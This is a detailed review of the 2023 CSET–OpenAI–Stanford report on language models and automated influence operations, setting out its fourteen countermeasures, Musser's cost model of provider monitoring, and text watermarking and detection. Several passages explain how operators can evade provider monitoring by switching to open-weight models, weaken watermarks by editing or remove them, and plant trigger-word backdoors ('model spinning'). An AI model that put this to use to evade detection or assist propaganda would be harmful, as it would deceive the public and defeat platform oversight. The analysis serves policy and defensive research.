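# The 2023 CSET–OpenAI–Stanford report on language models and influence operations: model access, release norms and other countermeasures

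## The report and how it judges countermeasures

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, is a report on how propagandists might use AI systems that write text and what developers, governments and online platforms could do about it. Its six authors came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre; OpenAI, which makes the GPT language models; and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which investigated online propaganda. The project began with a two-day workshop in October 2021, for which the authors circulated a white paper among 30 experts on disinformation, machine learning and policy. More than a year of research followed. The authors took many ideas from the workshop but do not present the report as its consensus.

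The report's six authors had some evidence to start from. Two of them, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova, had worked on CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at writing varied short messages on a set theme with little human help. In a survey, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they saw five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected.

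The report came out on 11 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Nobody had yet found a real influence campaign that used a language model. In CyberScoop's *Researchers: Large language models will revolutionize digital propaganda campaigns*, lead author Josh Goldstein said the group did not want to wait until the models were used this way at scale before thinking about countermeasures.

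### Influence operations and language models

Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. The definition covers true and false messages from any sender, including a true story that a foreign agent passes off as a local citizen's view and a government's covert campaign aimed at its own voters. Operators may want to persuade people, stir up those who already agree, or distract from an awkward story, which can be done without good writing.

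An influence operation can work through its content or by eroding trust in everything else people read. Money, quality and detectability limit what operators can do. The report's best illustration of these limits is the Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence that published news under the names of invented journalists. These journalists began to plagiarise one another. An editor at a publication that had received one of their articles asked about it, and the odd reply led the editor to investigate. A language model can write new articles in seconds, so operators who use one don't need to plagiarise.

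A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can produce new text on request. Its core is a neural network with up to hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the network predicts the next word of a document well. Training a leading model in 2022 cost at least tens of millions of dollars, though the company MosaicML reached the level of GPT-3 that year for under $500,000. Fine-tuning, an optional second step, trains an existing model further on a small set of examples to suit it to a task, and costs far less. A propagandist can therefore adapt somebody else's model without paying to train one from scratch.

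Whether that is possible depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model (the authors call these "public") and run or fine-tune it where the developer can neither see nor stop them. With access through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the provider's servers. Users send requests and receive text, and the provider can monitor, limit or block them. They can fine-tune the model only if the provider offers that as a service, which it can also monitor. In September 2022 the largest open-weight model, BLOOM, had 175 billion parameters, while Google's private PaLM had 540 billion.

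### What the authors expected

The forecast follows the researcher Camille François's disinformation scheme, which separates the actors behind a campaign, their behaviour, and the content they spread.

The authors expected cheaper text to attract more, and more varied, propagandists. They cite a researcher who fine-tuned a freely available model on posts from the message board 4chan and then published more than 30,000 of its posts there. They also cite a medical student who submitted machine-written comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Volunteers could not tell the student's comments from human ones. The authors also expected influence-for-hire firms to gain ground. Many of these firms look like ordinary marketing agencies and also do legitimate marketing work, so a provider that screens its customers will probably accept them.

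The expected changes in behaviour were partly a matter of scale. For example, operators who already test messages on one platform before spreading them on others could do so more cheaply. The report also anticipated a newer tactic, in which a chatbot argues with each target individually. Later evidence seems to support this expectation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) traces much of the AI's advantage to the number of checkable claims it makes in a conversation. When the experimenters limited the AI's rate of output, its persuasiveness fell to human levels. The advantage therefore seems to lie largely in volume, which fits the report's emphasis on scale. But the experiment provided willing conversation partners, whom a propagandist would have to find.

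As for content, the authors thought models would help most where human writers lack knowledge of their targets' language or culture. They also expected propaganda to become harder to discover. Platforms had often caught networks of fake accounts because they posted identical text ("copypasta"), and a model can word the same point differently every time. The authors judged quality from an early version of an experiment by Goldstein, Chao and Grossman (2024), *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, in which articles by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as real covert propaganda. When people edited the prompts and picked the best results, the articles were as persuasive or more so. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how readily models assist information operations, describes current models as able to write persuasive posts in dozens of languages at marginal cost.

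In their projections, the authors were highly confident only that language models would be useful for influence operations. They said it was unclear how propagandists would use them, and described the projections as plausible futures rather than explicit forecasts. Speaking to CyberScoop, Goldstein also warned against "threat inflation", since an operation that uses a language model may still change few minds.

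Several unknowns stood between the general judgment and anything more specific:

- which new abilities, such as sustained persuasive dialogue, would emerge as a by-product of ordinary research;
- whether propagandists would do better with models built or fine-tuned for influence than with general ones;
- how much governments, firms and propagandists themselves would invest;
- whether states or industries would form norms against using models for propaganda;
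- when easy tools for generating text would reach the public.

The report's table of the situation in 2022 was partly out of date by the time it was published. It records no free online tool for generating arbitrary state-of-the-art text at scale, and lists a free model with an easy interface as a possible future development. By publication, OpenAI (2022) was already offering ChatGPT free as a "research preview", with training meant to make it refuse inappropriate requests.

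### Four stages and fourteen countermeasures

The report organises the possible responses around the idea of a kill chain, a sequence of steps that an attacker must complete and a defender can try to break. Someone must build a capable model, the propagandist must get access to it, the generated text must reach people, and it must affect what they believe.

| Stage | What the propagandist needs | Countermeasures |
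|---|---|---|
| Model construction | A model that can write realistic text | (1) Developers build models with more detectable outputs; (2) developers build more fact-sensitive models; (3) developers spread "radioactive" data, altered imperceptibly so that models trained on it can later be recognised; (4) governments restrict the collection of training data; (5) governments control access to AI hardware |
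| Model access | Reliable use of such a model | (6) Providers impose stricter usage restrictions; (7) providers develop new norms for releasing models; (8) providers close security vulnerabilities |
| Content dissemination | Channels for distributing the text | (9) Platforms and providers work together to identify AI content; (10) platforms require proof of personhood, a check that an account belongs to a human being; (11) bodies that rely on public input reduce their exposure to misleading AI content; (12) industry widely adopts standards for provenance, a verifiable record of where content came from |
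| Belief formation | An audience open to influence | (13) Institutions run media literacy campaigns; (14) developers offer AI tools that help people judge what they read |

The executive summary has a shorter table with only twelve of these, which leaves out detectable outputs and security vulnerabilities.

Breaking one link in the chain may not stop an influence operation. A propagandist can get a model by using someone else's, building one or stealing one, and a measure at the access stage may block only one of these routes. Influence operations also worked before language models existed, so propagandists would go back to human writers even if measures at the first two stages succeeded completely. The report deliberately leaves out attempts to change what propagandists want to do, such as threats of retaliation, and ways to repair the harm once people have come to believe something. It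 names the institution that would carry out each measure but leaves open whether that institution should act voluntarily or be legally required to.

### The four tests, applied to fact-sensitive models

Goldstein and colleagues assess every measure by four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build it, politics aside. Social feasibility assumes the technology exists and concerns whether one institution can act without waiting for others, whether it has a reason to, and whether existing law, regulation and industry standards allow it. Downside risk covers side effects such as censorship, political capture of the measure, and bias towards particular views, cultures or languages. Impact is how far the measure would reduce the threat from AI-enabled operations.

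A measure can do very well on one criterion and very badly on another. The report's example is a plan to find and remove all AI-written text on the internet. This would eliminate the threat, but nobody can do it. Warning people about AI-written text is much easier but achieves much less.

The second countermeasure in the table, more fact-sensitive models, shows how the tests apply to a serious proposal. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, so the models may repeat a widespread false belief as readily as the truth. Under this proposal, developers would also reward accuracy, in the hope that a propagandist who obtains the model will find it less able to produce falsehoods.

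The authors were fairly optimistic about technical feasibility. Developers had already made models more accurate by letting them search the web, rewarding correct answers during training, and revising outputs to fit the evidence. However, keeping a model up to date might require frequent and expensive retraining. The authors were less optimistic about social feasibility, because if only some developers build truthful models, propagandists will use the others. The measure therefore needs broad agreement among competitors.

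Training a model to stick closely to the truth could help propagandists, because in skilled hands it might persuade better than a model that often makes false claims. The report also notes that any such training embeds somebody's view of which claims are true. *InfoOps Bench* describes a similar problem, in which some models scored as safer because they filtered out factually grounded claims critical of China as politically sensitive.

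Making models more accurate would have only a partial impact on influence operations, because successful operations usually build on some truth. Propagandists can still use an accurate model to select facts misleadingly, slant them, make claims that nobody can check, or write under a false name.

Experiments have since tested parts of this reasoning. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a model argue for conspiracy theories and, in one version, instructed it to use only accurate information. In 14.8% of those conversations the model did not make the case at all, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Where it did make the case, it kept 64% of the persuasive effect it had without the instruction. The constraint thus weakened the propaganda but left most of its effect, much as the report's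 verdict on impact would suggest. The test favoured the countermeasure, because a propagandist who writes the instructions would leave that one out. Developers would have to train the same restraint into the model.

The idea that truth might persuade better has less support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) shows that models persuade more when they offer more checkable claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Supervised fine-tuning, one kind of further training, raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and left persuasiveness statistically unchanged. On that evidence, greater accuracy has no clear benefit for a propagandist and does little harm.

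The measure may also accomplish more than the authors allowed. They stress the slanted half-truth, but in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders trying to steer people towards an answer made outright false statements more often than misleading ones. False statements appeared in 51% of conversations with an AI persuader and misleading statements in 37%, and human persuaders showed the same preference. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. A model that refused to state falsehoods could not have used the more common technique. These persuaders were free to lie, though, so the figures show which technique they preferred but not how well they would have done without false statements.

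### Limits the authors set

The report covers only text, not images, audio or video. The authors chose text because researchers had studied it less, machine-written text seemed especially hard to recognise, and access to it was spreading fast. They discuss law and policy mainly for the United States, and they do not analyse what any particular government or group is likely to do. They also disclose that several of them worked directly for AI developers and that they do not represent many of the communities influence operations may affect. The disclosure matters most for the measures on model access, because OpenAI was selling API access to its own models at the time.

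The authors' summary for the Stanford Internet Observatory, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, states that they "do not explicitly endorse or rate mitigations", and the report does not sort the fourteen countermeasures into those worth trying and those to ignore. The authors do conclude that no measure is at once technically feasible, institutionally tractable, safe from second-order risks and highly effective. This is a rating of sorts, but without scores or thresholds. The report gives each measure a sentence or two on each criterion, and a reader with a slightly lower standard for "highly effective" might decide that one or two meet all four.

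The measures also have different weaknesses. A developer can fix its own security vulnerabilities without anyone else's agreement and at no obvious risk, but this does not affect models that are already public. A media literacy campaign needs no new technology, but it may teach people to distrust genuine news. The report therefore argues for combining several measures, while conceding that very few would stop a well-resourced, uncooperative state from building its own model.

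## Restricting access to models and setting norms for their release

In 2022 developers' terms for outside users ranged from no access at all to a free download. The report lists twelve leading models, and these four show the range:

| Access | What an outsider could get | Example | Parameters | Training computation (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Nothing | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 8.3 |
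| API | Outputs only | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 1 |
| Licence | A copy, for researchers who accepted limits such as a ban on military use | OPT-175B (Meta) | 175 billion | 1.4 |
| Public | A copy, for anyone | BLOOM (BigScience) | 175 billion | 2.0 |

Goldstein and colleagues use training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability. BLOOM ranked above GPT-3 by that measure, although the figures leave out the extra training OpenAI had since given GPT-3 to make it follow instructions. PaLM ranked far above both, but propagandists couldn't use it. The relevant comparison for them was between public models and API models, and in 2022 the API models were not obviously larger.

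### Five restrictions and a collective action problem

The report describes five ways a provider can restrict the use of its API. The provider can ask applicants what they want the model for and cut them off if they do something else. OpenAI did this at first with GPT-3, but by November 2021 it had replaced the review with a faster, more automated sign-up. A provider can also forbid customers to build applications that pass other people's text straight to the model, because a customer's chatbot would give access to users the provider has never screened.

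A provider can be stricter still and admit only known companies and research organisations, as Huawei seems to have planned for its PanGu-α model, though influence-for-hire firms might well get through. Limiting the number of outputs per user would hamper mass posting, but not an operation that needs only a few articles for a fake news site. Providers can also block certain requests. OpenAI tried to screen out "violent, adult, or political" content in its image generator DALL·E 2, but such a filter needs constant updating as new controversies arise.

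All five take staff time, lead to appeals and lose the provider customers. They also do little good unless other providers are equally strict, because a propagandist turned away by one company can go to another. Each provider therefore gains by being a little laxer than its competitors, though all might prefer that everyone be strict. OpenAI's record fits this collective action problem. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, notes that OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 for about eighteen months, but kept one for DALL·E 2 for only five months.

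Industry standards or regulation could hold model providers to the same rules. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint guidelines in June 2022, though the report said it was too early to tell whether these would last. Even full agreement among API providers would not stop propagandists if an open-weight model were as good and as easy to use. The report therefore claimed only that monitoring could deny propagandists "some financial benefit" as long as the best API model was significantly better than the best open one. The size of that benefit depends on how much a model is worth to them.

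### When a model saves money

Suppose a writer earns a wage of w per hour and writes L_h posts in that time. Each post then costs w/L_h. With a model, the same person reviews drafts and keeps the usable ones. Let L_r be the number of drafts they can review in an hour, c the cost of generating one draft, and p the share of drafts that are usable. On average they must go through 1/p drafts to find one they can post, so the model is cheaper when

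(w/L_r + c) / p < w/L_h

For a model that already exists, c is usually a small fraction of the labour cost. If it is set to zero, the wage cancels out and the condition becomes

L_r / L_h > 1/p

If one draft in five is usable (p = 0.2), the reviewer has to get through more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post to save money. A writer who earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour costs 40 cents per post. Reviewing 75 drafts an hour would break even. At 90 drafts an hour, a usable post costs 33 cents, or 13 cents if the model improves until half its drafts are usable. Low wages don't change the threshold, but they reduce the saving.

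Musser, one of the report's authors, put ranges on these quantities and drew 10,000 random combinations from them:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $1.41–9.53 | Job advertisements and press reports on Russian troll farms |
| Posts written per hour | 5–25 | Press reports on the same operations |
| Speed of reviewing relative to writing | 2–10 times | Studies of programmers who use AI assistants |
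| Cost of one draft | $0.0006–0.024 | API prices in 2023, with a margin for operators who run their own model |
| Working time lost when a provider bans an account | 0.5–2 hours | Musser's own estimate, which he calls perhaps generous |

On average, a model began to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable (95% range 12% to 51%). If 75% were usable and nobody monitored the model, an operator would save about $3 million over 10 million posts (range $430,000 to $9.4 million), roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them. That is a large campaign, but Twitter's partial data for 2018 to 2021 contain more than 10 million posts each from operations linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The wage and output figures are almost entirely Russian, and the estimate covers only writing, not running fake accounts, which can cost more.

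### What monitoring costs a propagandist

Musser models monitoring as an expected cost of λP per draft, where λ is the probability that a draft leads the provider to notice and ban the account, and P is the value of the working time the operator loses setting up a new one. Unusable drafts add to the cost too, because the provider sees every draft.

If operators' only alternative is human writers, good monitoring can eliminate the model's advantage. One ban per thousand drafts would have little effect on operators. To deter them completely from using a model whose output is usable 75% of the time, the provider would have to catch them about once in every 25 drafts. Depending on the model's quality, monitoring could cost operators from just under $1 million to about $3.5 million over 10 million posts.

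An open-weight model changes this, because the operator can switch to it instead of going back to human writers. Let p₁ be the usable share for the API model and p₂ the share for the open one. Ignoring set-up costs, the operator stays with the API only while

λP < (w/L_r + c) × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

The right-hand side is the extra work that the worse model causes. If the open model is 90% as reliable as the API model and both are usable more than half the time, one ban per 500 drafts is enough to make the operator switch to the open model, and monitoring can cost them at most $250,000 over the whole campaign. If the two models are equally good, monitoring can't cost them anything. Musser also gives a maximum of $740,000 for models with 75% and 70% usable output, but this does not fit his inequality, which yields about $96,000 with his average values. Once the operator has switched, stricter monitoring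 adds nothing to their costs, and the API provider can no longer see their activity.

Set-up costs favour the API for small campaigns. Musser supposes that an operator could spend $600 fine-tuning an open model to match an API model whose output is 85% usable. At one ban per thousand API drafts, switching to the open model would save money after about 130,000 posts. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would save money only above roughly 410 million posts.

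Real propagandists may not calculate like this. Musser suspects that many use whatever is convenient, and points to Twitter accounts that were posting ChatGPT's refusal messages word for word in April 2023. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who were still using ChatGPT accounts, which the company then banned. Monitoring evidently still catches some people who could have downloaded a model, but it can't show how many others have already done so.

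### Norms for releasing models, and for using them

None of these restrictions works once a model's weights are published, so the report also considers norms for release. Science has a long-standing norm of sharing, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the "communism" of the scientific ethos, and AI research relied on it for decades.

OpenAI twice departed from the norm of releasing models openly. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but delayed the full release so that people could assess the model and its effects in stages. A year later it did not release GPT-3 and instead sold access through an API. Both decisions drew serious criticism. *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, a response to GPT-2, suggested by its title that the alarm was overdone. API access also makes it harder for outside researchers to replicate or improve a model, because they can only send it queries.

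GPT-2 eventually became fully public, and a medical student used it to generate comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme in October 2019. Withholding GPT-3 set a more lasting precedent, as API access had become fairly common among developers of leading models by 2022.

Goldstein and colleagues do not say which norms developers should adopt, but they list candidates:

- staged release;
- a framework for weighing the risks of publishing a model's weights;
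- safety review before publication;
- channels through which the public can report misuse.

These norms apply at different times. Risk assessment and prepublication review happen before outsiders have the model, when the developer can still change its plans but has to guess how people will misuse the model. Staged release replaces some of the guessing with evidence, but only about the weaker versions, and covert operations may not be discovered before the next stage. Reports of misuse are most useful when the model is offered through an API, because the provider can act on them. A developer that has published its weights can only apply what it learns to its next model. To uphold such norms, the report suggests a body for researchers who work on language, similar to the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group.

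The main objection to restricting access is that it concentrates knowledge and power in a few companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes projects that depend on owning a model. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. The report's norms mainly concern cutting-edge language models, which neither project seems to need. The worry about power is harder to answer, because release norms benefit the companies that would write them. A firm that sells API access gains by keeping its weights private and loses by turning customers away, which may be why API-only release spread while OpenAI's review of intended uses disappeared.

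Norms for use apply to anyone who has a model. The report's example is GPT-4chan, which a researcher fine-tuned on 4chan posts and then deployed on the board. The underlying model was already public, so its developer could not control this use. Other AI researchers condemned the deployment in an open letter, citing the lack of community norms as their reason for speaking out. States could likewise agree not to use language models for propaganda, and the marketing industry could refuse to sell AI-enabled influence operations to politicians.

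The report draws hope from political scientists who have argued that norms restrained the use of nuclear weapons, assassination and mercenaries even when a cost-benefit calculation favoured them. The comparison seems weak because a covert influence campaign, unlike a nuclear strike, is designed to hide who is behind it, and other states can't easily punish a violation they can't attribute. Still, only a norm on how models are used could cover those that are already public.

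### Theft, hardware and training data

Propagandists might also steal a model or tamper with one remotely. In a "model spinning" attack, for example, the attacker alters a model so that it gives slanted output whenever a chosen trigger word appears. Providers can hire teams to simulate such attacks, including attacks by insiders, though these teams won't find every weakness.

Governments could try to stop new models from being built. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and such controls are partly enforceable because the supply chain is concentrated. Finding out who is training a language model is harder. By one estimate in the report, less than 0.5% of the world's cloud computing could train a model 200 times larger than the largest at the time, and the same machines might be doing other work, such as simulating the climate.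 Controls on training data would affect many other industries, and in the United States they would need privacy laws that did not exist. Illinois forced Clearview AI to screen residents' faces out of its training data, but faces are a much narrower category than text. Musser's estimate of 410 million posts suggests a more basic problem with both measures, which is that few propagandists have reason to train a model from scratch while they can adapt an open one.

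### The gap between closed and open models since 2023

The condition that closed models stay significantly ahead became harder to meet within weeks of the report's publication. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, much as it had with OPT-175B. About a week later somebody posted the weights on 4chan for anyone to download. Licensed access depends on every recipient keeping the files private, and a leak can't be undone. That March, Stanford researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model for under $600 to perform at about the level of GPT-3.5. Musser took his figure from this result.

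Later releases were deliberate. The timeline in Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*, includes Llama 2, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss. OpenAI, which had set the precedent for restricting access with GPT-2 and GPT-3, published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Governments have not imposed a stricter norm either. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

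Open models still lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

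The condition still holds if "significant" means a few months of general progress, but that is probably the wrong measure for writing propaganda. Musser's inequality depends on the difference between the two models' shares of usable output on the propagandist's own task, and that difference shrinks as both shares approach 100%. On his average figures, if 95% of an open model's posts were usable, a flawless closed model would be worth only about $50,000 more over 10 million posts. GPT-3 could already write articles nearly as persuasive as real propaganda, and today's open models are far more capable.

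Closed models' lead may matter more for long, complex jobs. Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both complete software tasks that would take a person up to eight hours, but closed models still do better on tasks of eight to twelve hours. A ban from closed models would hurt an operator who wants an AI agent to build and run a network of fake news sites more than one who wants short posts, but on the same estimate open models catch up in about four months.

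### What providers' rules say now

The large providers have mostly stopped vetting users before giving them access and rely on monitoring their use instead. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, "assume the very best of our users", but warn that the company monitors use and that anyone who breaks the rules may lose access. OpenAI also gives developers tools to moderate their own users. This is a less restrictive way to address the risks of customers' chatbots than the ban on open-ended applications that the report considered.

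Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more specific about influence operations. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were spread across several sections. Since 12 November, a single section on deceptive campaigns has covered both political and commercial activity. It forbids users from hiding who is behind a message, amplifying content through fake accounts, or building tools and infrastructure for influence operations. The rule on tools and infrastructure matters now that models can work on their own for long stretches, because an operator may want Claude to write software without asking it for any propaganda.

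At the same time, Anthropic has loosened its rules on open persuasion. Political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). The distinction between a candidate who tailors messages openly and an operator who does so under a false name matches the report's definition of an influence operation, but it is harder to enforce than a blanket ban. The two may send Claude identical requests, and the false name may appear only when the text is posted elsewhere.

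## Detecting AI text, showing its origin and preparing readers

### Radioactive data

Even if propagandists can get a model, defenders can still try to recognise its output. Researchers at Meta imperceptibly altered images in a way that slightly distorts the training of any model that learns from them. They could then recognise such a model even when they had altered as little as 1% of its training data. Goldstein and colleagues considered whether text altered in a similar way, called "radioactive" text, could make language models recognisable too.

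The 2023 CSET–OpenAI–Stanford report doubts that AI text can carry a hidden pattern that would identify a single post. A photograph contains millions of values that can be changed slightly without anyone noticing, whereas a sentence has perhaps twenty words and a change to any of them is visible. The report also raises the concern that operators could detect and screen out any pattern clear enough to identify a single post.

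Developers could put radioactive text into their own training data, but propagandists would then prefer models from developers who had not done so. Alternatively, a company or government could spread the text across the web so that all future models would be trained on it. This would not require developers to agree, but it would not affect existing models, would work only in the language of the altered text, and might fail if developers filtered their data. It would also mean secretly reshaping the internet, a serious ethical problem according to the report.

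A related idea still appears in *TextSeal* (2026), a text watermark intended partly for "distillation protection", meaning protection against people who train a new model on an existing model's output. Such protection is more useful to a developer guarding its product than to a platform looking for propaganda.

### How a text watermark works

Watermarks have made much more progress. Google has used one called SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. In its simplest form, the model draws two candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities. A secret key, combined with the few words before, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the model writes the candidate with the higher score. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recompute the scores. About half the words in unmarked text score 1. In marked text the expected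 share is

1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where C is the probability that both draws produce the same word. If two words are equally likely, C is 1/2 and the share rises to 62.5%. If the model is 99% sure of the next word, the share is only 50.5%. Factual statements and computer code, which leave little choice of words, therefore carry a weak signal.

Short texts are difficult because chance alone can produce a high share. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give a cautious test that flags at most 1% of unmarked texts. In a passage of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the share of 1s must exceed

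1/2 + √(ln 100 / 2n)

This comes to 53% for 2,000 tokens, 61% for 200 and 71% for 50, which is roughly the length of a social media post. Even a text made entirely of choices between two equally likely words would usually fail the test at 50 tokens. Working systems strengthen the signal with several rounds of scoring, but they still need a reasonably long passage.

Editing weakens the signal quickly, because each score typically depends on a word and the four before it. If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the original bias remains. The detector then needs about eighteen times as much text to reach the same confidence.

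### How reliable the deployed watermarks are

OpenAI's own figures show a similar decline. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's watermark detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a false-positive rate of 1%, but 17% after a quarter of the words change.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. At the same false-positive rate, their detector found 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On code it did little better than chance. They used a simple detector that averages the scores, so Google and Anthropic may do better, but neither company has released the material outsiders would need to check. The watermark changed the quality of ordinary prose no more than rerunning the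 model with a different random seed did, which weakens the objection that watermarks make text worse.

Detectors with rates like these are hard to use on individual posts. Suppose a platform checks a million human-written posts and 10,000 unedited posts from OpenAI's models, all 200 tokens long. By OpenAI's figures, it would correctly flag 8,000 posts and wrongly flag 10,000. It would do better to pool posts from accounts it already suspects of working together, since forty short posts may add up to 2,000 tokens. The report likewise suggested that platforms might be able to attribute large batches of text but not single posts.

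A positive result also can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). For example, a human-written statement that a press officer has Claude translate will carry the mark. A propagandist may also remove the mark by rewriting Claude's draft.

Goldstein and colleagues thought detectable models might be socially infeasible because all developers would have to take part. For a while they were right. OpenAI built a text watermark but said in 2024 that it was holding it back because it worried that false positives would add up at scale and that the burden would fall unevenly on people who write in a second language. The European Union then made marking AI-generated content a legal requirement, and by August 2026 about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed a code of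 practice on how to do it.

Anthropic watermarks text from supported Claude models worldwide. OpenAI is starting with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and lets API customers elsewhere opt in (Sharma, 2026, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*). An operator who targets Europeans from outside the EU may therefore receive unmarked text, and one who uses the API has no reason to opt in. Open-weight models are a larger gap, since whoever runs the model controls word selection and can leave the watermark out.

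### Matching posts with providers' records

A provider that keeps its models' outputs can recognise them without a watermark. The report describes an arrangement in which a platform sends suspicious posts to the provider, which searches its records for a match. If it finds one, it knows which customer generated the text and can look for that customer's other outputs on the platform, so a single post could expose a whole network of accounts.

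The report describes an advantage over strict access rules: honest customers would barely notice the monitoring, and providers could keep its details secret. But searching a provider's stored outputs for exact matches fails as soon as someone changes a word. Searching for near matches is less certain, though it might still identify a campaign that posts a lot. Platforms can't submit messages they can't read, such as those in encrypted WhatsApp channels, and some platforms, such as Gab, seemed unlikely to cooperate. If the model is open-weight, there may be no provider that holds its outputs.

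Watermark detectors could now do part of this job without stored outputs, but they identify the model, not the customer. Anthropic says its mark carries nothing that could identify a user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a different key and then trace marked text to its source. This would also let the provider trace whistle-blowers and dissidents, and outsiders cannot verify whether a company uses one shared key or a separate key for each customer.

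Access to the detectors is also narrow. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* offers a private preview to eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. It does not mention social media platforms, the partners the 2023 report had in mind. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* offers access to researchers first. Each company has its own key, so anyone checking a text has to ask each one separately.

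### Proof of personhood

Platforms could also check that a human is behind each account. The report considers live videos, other biometric checks and occasional tests before posting. These measures target automated accounts and would not stop a person from pasting in AI text. For example, an operator might set up a bot to post harmless remarks every few hours so that the account looks genuine, and log in only to add the political messages.

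A troll farm can get round such checks by buying another SIM card or paying cheap labour to appear in a video, and the authors doubted that the cost would deter a well-funded operation. An account that has passed a check might even seem more trustworthy. Operators can also use email and fake news sites, which the checks don't cover. The checks would also take some anonymity from ordinary users, many of whom want it for good reasons.

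In 2024 a group that included Renée DiResta, one of the report's authors, and Steven Adler, who had attended its workshop, proposed "personhood credentials" as a way to verify people with less loss of privacy. An issuer, such as a government, checks a person once and gives them a single credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have one without revealing who they are, and the cryptography prevents different websites from linking the holder's accounts. The scheme protects anonymity better than it prevents the use of hired labour, because people could still rent out their credentials. However, an operator would need a new accomplice for each extra account on a site, whereas today one worker can pass many checks. The scheme also gives issuers the power to decide who counts as a person online.

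### Protecting public consultations

Governments that ask citizens for comments face a similar problem, and the stakes of each message are higher. After the student's GPT-2 comments passed for human ones in Idaho, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner ran a larger test on elected politicians. They sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators. GPT-3 wrote half of the emails and students wrote the other half. Legislators answered the machine-written emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no detectable difference on others. A reply shows only that an office took the message for a constituent's, not that it influenced a vote. Still, legislators who judge public opinion by counting emails could be misled.

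Fake comments predate language models. In 2017 internet providers funded 8.5 million of them to the US communications regulator on net neutrality, many under the names of real customers. Investigators could recognise the campaign because the comments followed a template with a few synonyms swapped. A language model would remove that clue but not the false names, which agencies can check however the text was written. In a US government audit that the report cites, up to 30% of people whose email addresses appeared on comments at some agencies said they had not written them, and many agencies did not check commenters' identities.

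The report therefore suggests stronger authentication, but cautions that extra steps may discourage real people from taking part. Warning officials about fakes could also lead them to discount genuine opinion. Watermarks are technically better suited to consultations than to social media because the comments are often longer. But they could mislead officials, because they would mark a comment from someone who used AI to put their own view into good English just as they would mark one from a fake resident.

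### Signed records and the duty to mark AI content

Provenance standards help honest publishers show where their material came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of software firms, hardware makers, publishers and platforms, has developed one. A camera or editing program attaches a record of details such as the date, the device and later edits to a file, and signs it cryptographically so that others can detect tampering.

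When someone copies a paragraph out of a document, the record of its origin stays behind in the file. Goldstein and colleagues thought that tracking raw text would require radical changes to the internet's basic protocols. They also warned that records naming an author could endanger anonymous speech.

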